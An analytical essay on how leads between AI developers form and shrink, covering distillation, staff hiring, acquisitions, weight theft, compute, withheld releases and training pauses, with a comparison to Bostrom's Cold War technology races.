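Developers used to learn each other's methods mainly from publications, but the leading American companies now publish less about how they train their best models. A developer can also reveal a lot without publishing a method, as Davidson thought OpenAI did when it announced o1. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model, which left later followers with much less to work out. Anthropic redacted material from METR's November report partly to avoid helping other developers. If Anthropic is right that this material could have helped them, part of its lead consists of ideas that can be passed on in a few dozen pages.

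A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. This is hard to prevent, because selling access to a model means selling its outputs. But distillation copies only what the outputs contain. The Decoder suggests that this limit may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at offensive cyber tasks than the leading American models. American developers block many requests for help with such tasks, so a rival would have few examples to train on. If that is the reason, restrictions on a dangerous ability also slow its spread to other developers.

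Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors at very high pay. Its previous flagship model, Llama 4, had disappointed many users. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 3.3 points below the best public model at the time, a gap of about three months' progress. The new staff don't account for all of the improvement, because Meta was also spending heavily on chips. Anthropic evidently thinks individuals matter, since the data it gave METR showed how much progress came from particular members of staff.

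Companies can buy knowledge too. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several leading developers, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of Meta's AI work. Some of Scale's other customers then stopped using it, presumably because they did not want Meta to learn about their projects. A wealthy developer that is short of ideas can therefore catch up faster, but its rivals can react once they hear about the purchase.

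Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because a successful thief has good reason to hide it. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Those documents would have helped a rival build AI infrastructure, but stolen model weights would give it a finished model at once. *AI 2027* includes such a theft in its scenario. A rival that stole weights would still need its own researchers and chips to build the next generation.

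### What makes a lead grow

Computing power is the most obvious advantage a leader can have, and it is concentrated in a few countries. In early 2025, the United States had roughly three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, though these supercomputers were only a small part of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all used less computing power in training than GPT-4 did in 2023.

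Those companies have still stayed within a year of the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score about eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of the estimated training compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed for each level of ability over time, so a follower can reach an old frontier with far fewer chips than the leader needed. Reaching a new frontier first with so few chips would be much harder.

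More computing power does not guarantee a lead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147.1, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. How a developer uses its chips matters a lot, at least over a single generation.

Revenue pays for chips, and it depends only partly on which company is ahead. In the Menlo Ventures survey, six times as many customers had upgraded with their existing supplier as had moved to another. A company that leads for seven weeks therefore wins few customers from its rivals. This protects the large developers from each other and makes it hard for a newcomer with a slightly better model to earn enough to keep up.

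Secrecy probably widens the gap between the leading companies and everyone else more than the gap between the leaders, who can still hire one another's staff. AI that does research may have the same effect. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong internal models, both speed up. A developer that has to rely on the models they sell does its research with older AI, and it will fall further behind if the leaders hold their best models back for longer. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, but METR has not made a similar assessment of another developer, so it is too early to know whether Anthropic is pulling away.

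The lag of open-weight models is a partial check on whether the leaders' advantages are growing. If they were growing quickly, the lag should have grown too. It rose from three months to four on the ECI, a change small enough to come from the different periods covered and the uncertainty in the scores. However, the index compares released models, so a growing advantage inside the laboratories would show up only later or in part.

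### Pauses and withheld releases

A developer that withholds a model can lead without appearing to. Anthropic probably led this way with Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April 2026, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic reached the top of the public index only in June, when it released Fable 5.

Epoch AI reports that outside partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using Mythos to find and fix software flaws. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Withholding the model from others gave defenders a head start, but it also let Anthropic decide who benefited.

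A pause in training sets the developer back further. At 14 points a year, a laboratory that stops for four weeks while its rivals continue falls behind by about 1.1 points. In mid-2026 that would have been enough to determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic led, but Google would have caught up only if both had stopped for about five months.

The pauses of 2026 did not obviously change the ranking of publicly released models, since OpenAI and Anthropic released new leading models within days of each other in November. They may have changed the ranking of unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Anthropic still finished training a new model, Model 4, in September or October.

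How a pause affects a developer's lead depends heavily on what it pauses. If it stops training, it loses ground to anyone who continues. If it only delays a release and lets its own researchers keep using the model, its research can continue at full speed while rivals lose the chance to study the model's outputs. Such a delay mainly costs the developer revenue. It may make the public safer for a while, but it could also lengthen the developer's lead.

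### Bostrom's technology races

Bostrom took his range of lead times, from about one month to 60, from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The dates below are for the first successful test or launch, except for multiple warheads, where they are for deployment:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
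| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 60 months |

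The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on public rankings is near the bottom of this range, and open-weight models lag by about as much as the runners-up did in the satellite and fusion-bomb races. By Bostrom's reasoning, with leads this short, several projects could go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted years, but perhaps not if it lasted weeks.

The comparison is weak, partly because the gaps depend on what counts as success. The Soviet device of 1953 was not a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in November 1955, which would make the gap three years. Similarly, the first American in space made a short flight up and down, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Yuri Gagarin did. Gaps measured with AI benchmarks have the same problem, as GLM-5.2's two very different lags show.

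These races also had a fixed goal. Once the Soviet Union had a working bomb, it had caught up in the way that mattered most, even if American bombs were better. But an AI developer that reaches the leader's old level may find that the leader is now much further ahead. The two superpowers were rival states with largely separate industries, whereas AI companies buy chips from the same suppliers, hire from the same small group of researchers and sell their products to one another's staff. These connections should make AI leads shorter than those in Bostrom's examples.

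AI could extend the leader's advantage by speeding up research. If an AI system made its developer's researchers many times faster, a four-month lead could amount to years of progress at the ordinary pace, as it does in *AI 2027*. In the Cold War races, people did the research on both sides, and none of the six technologies sped up work on its own successor nearly that much.
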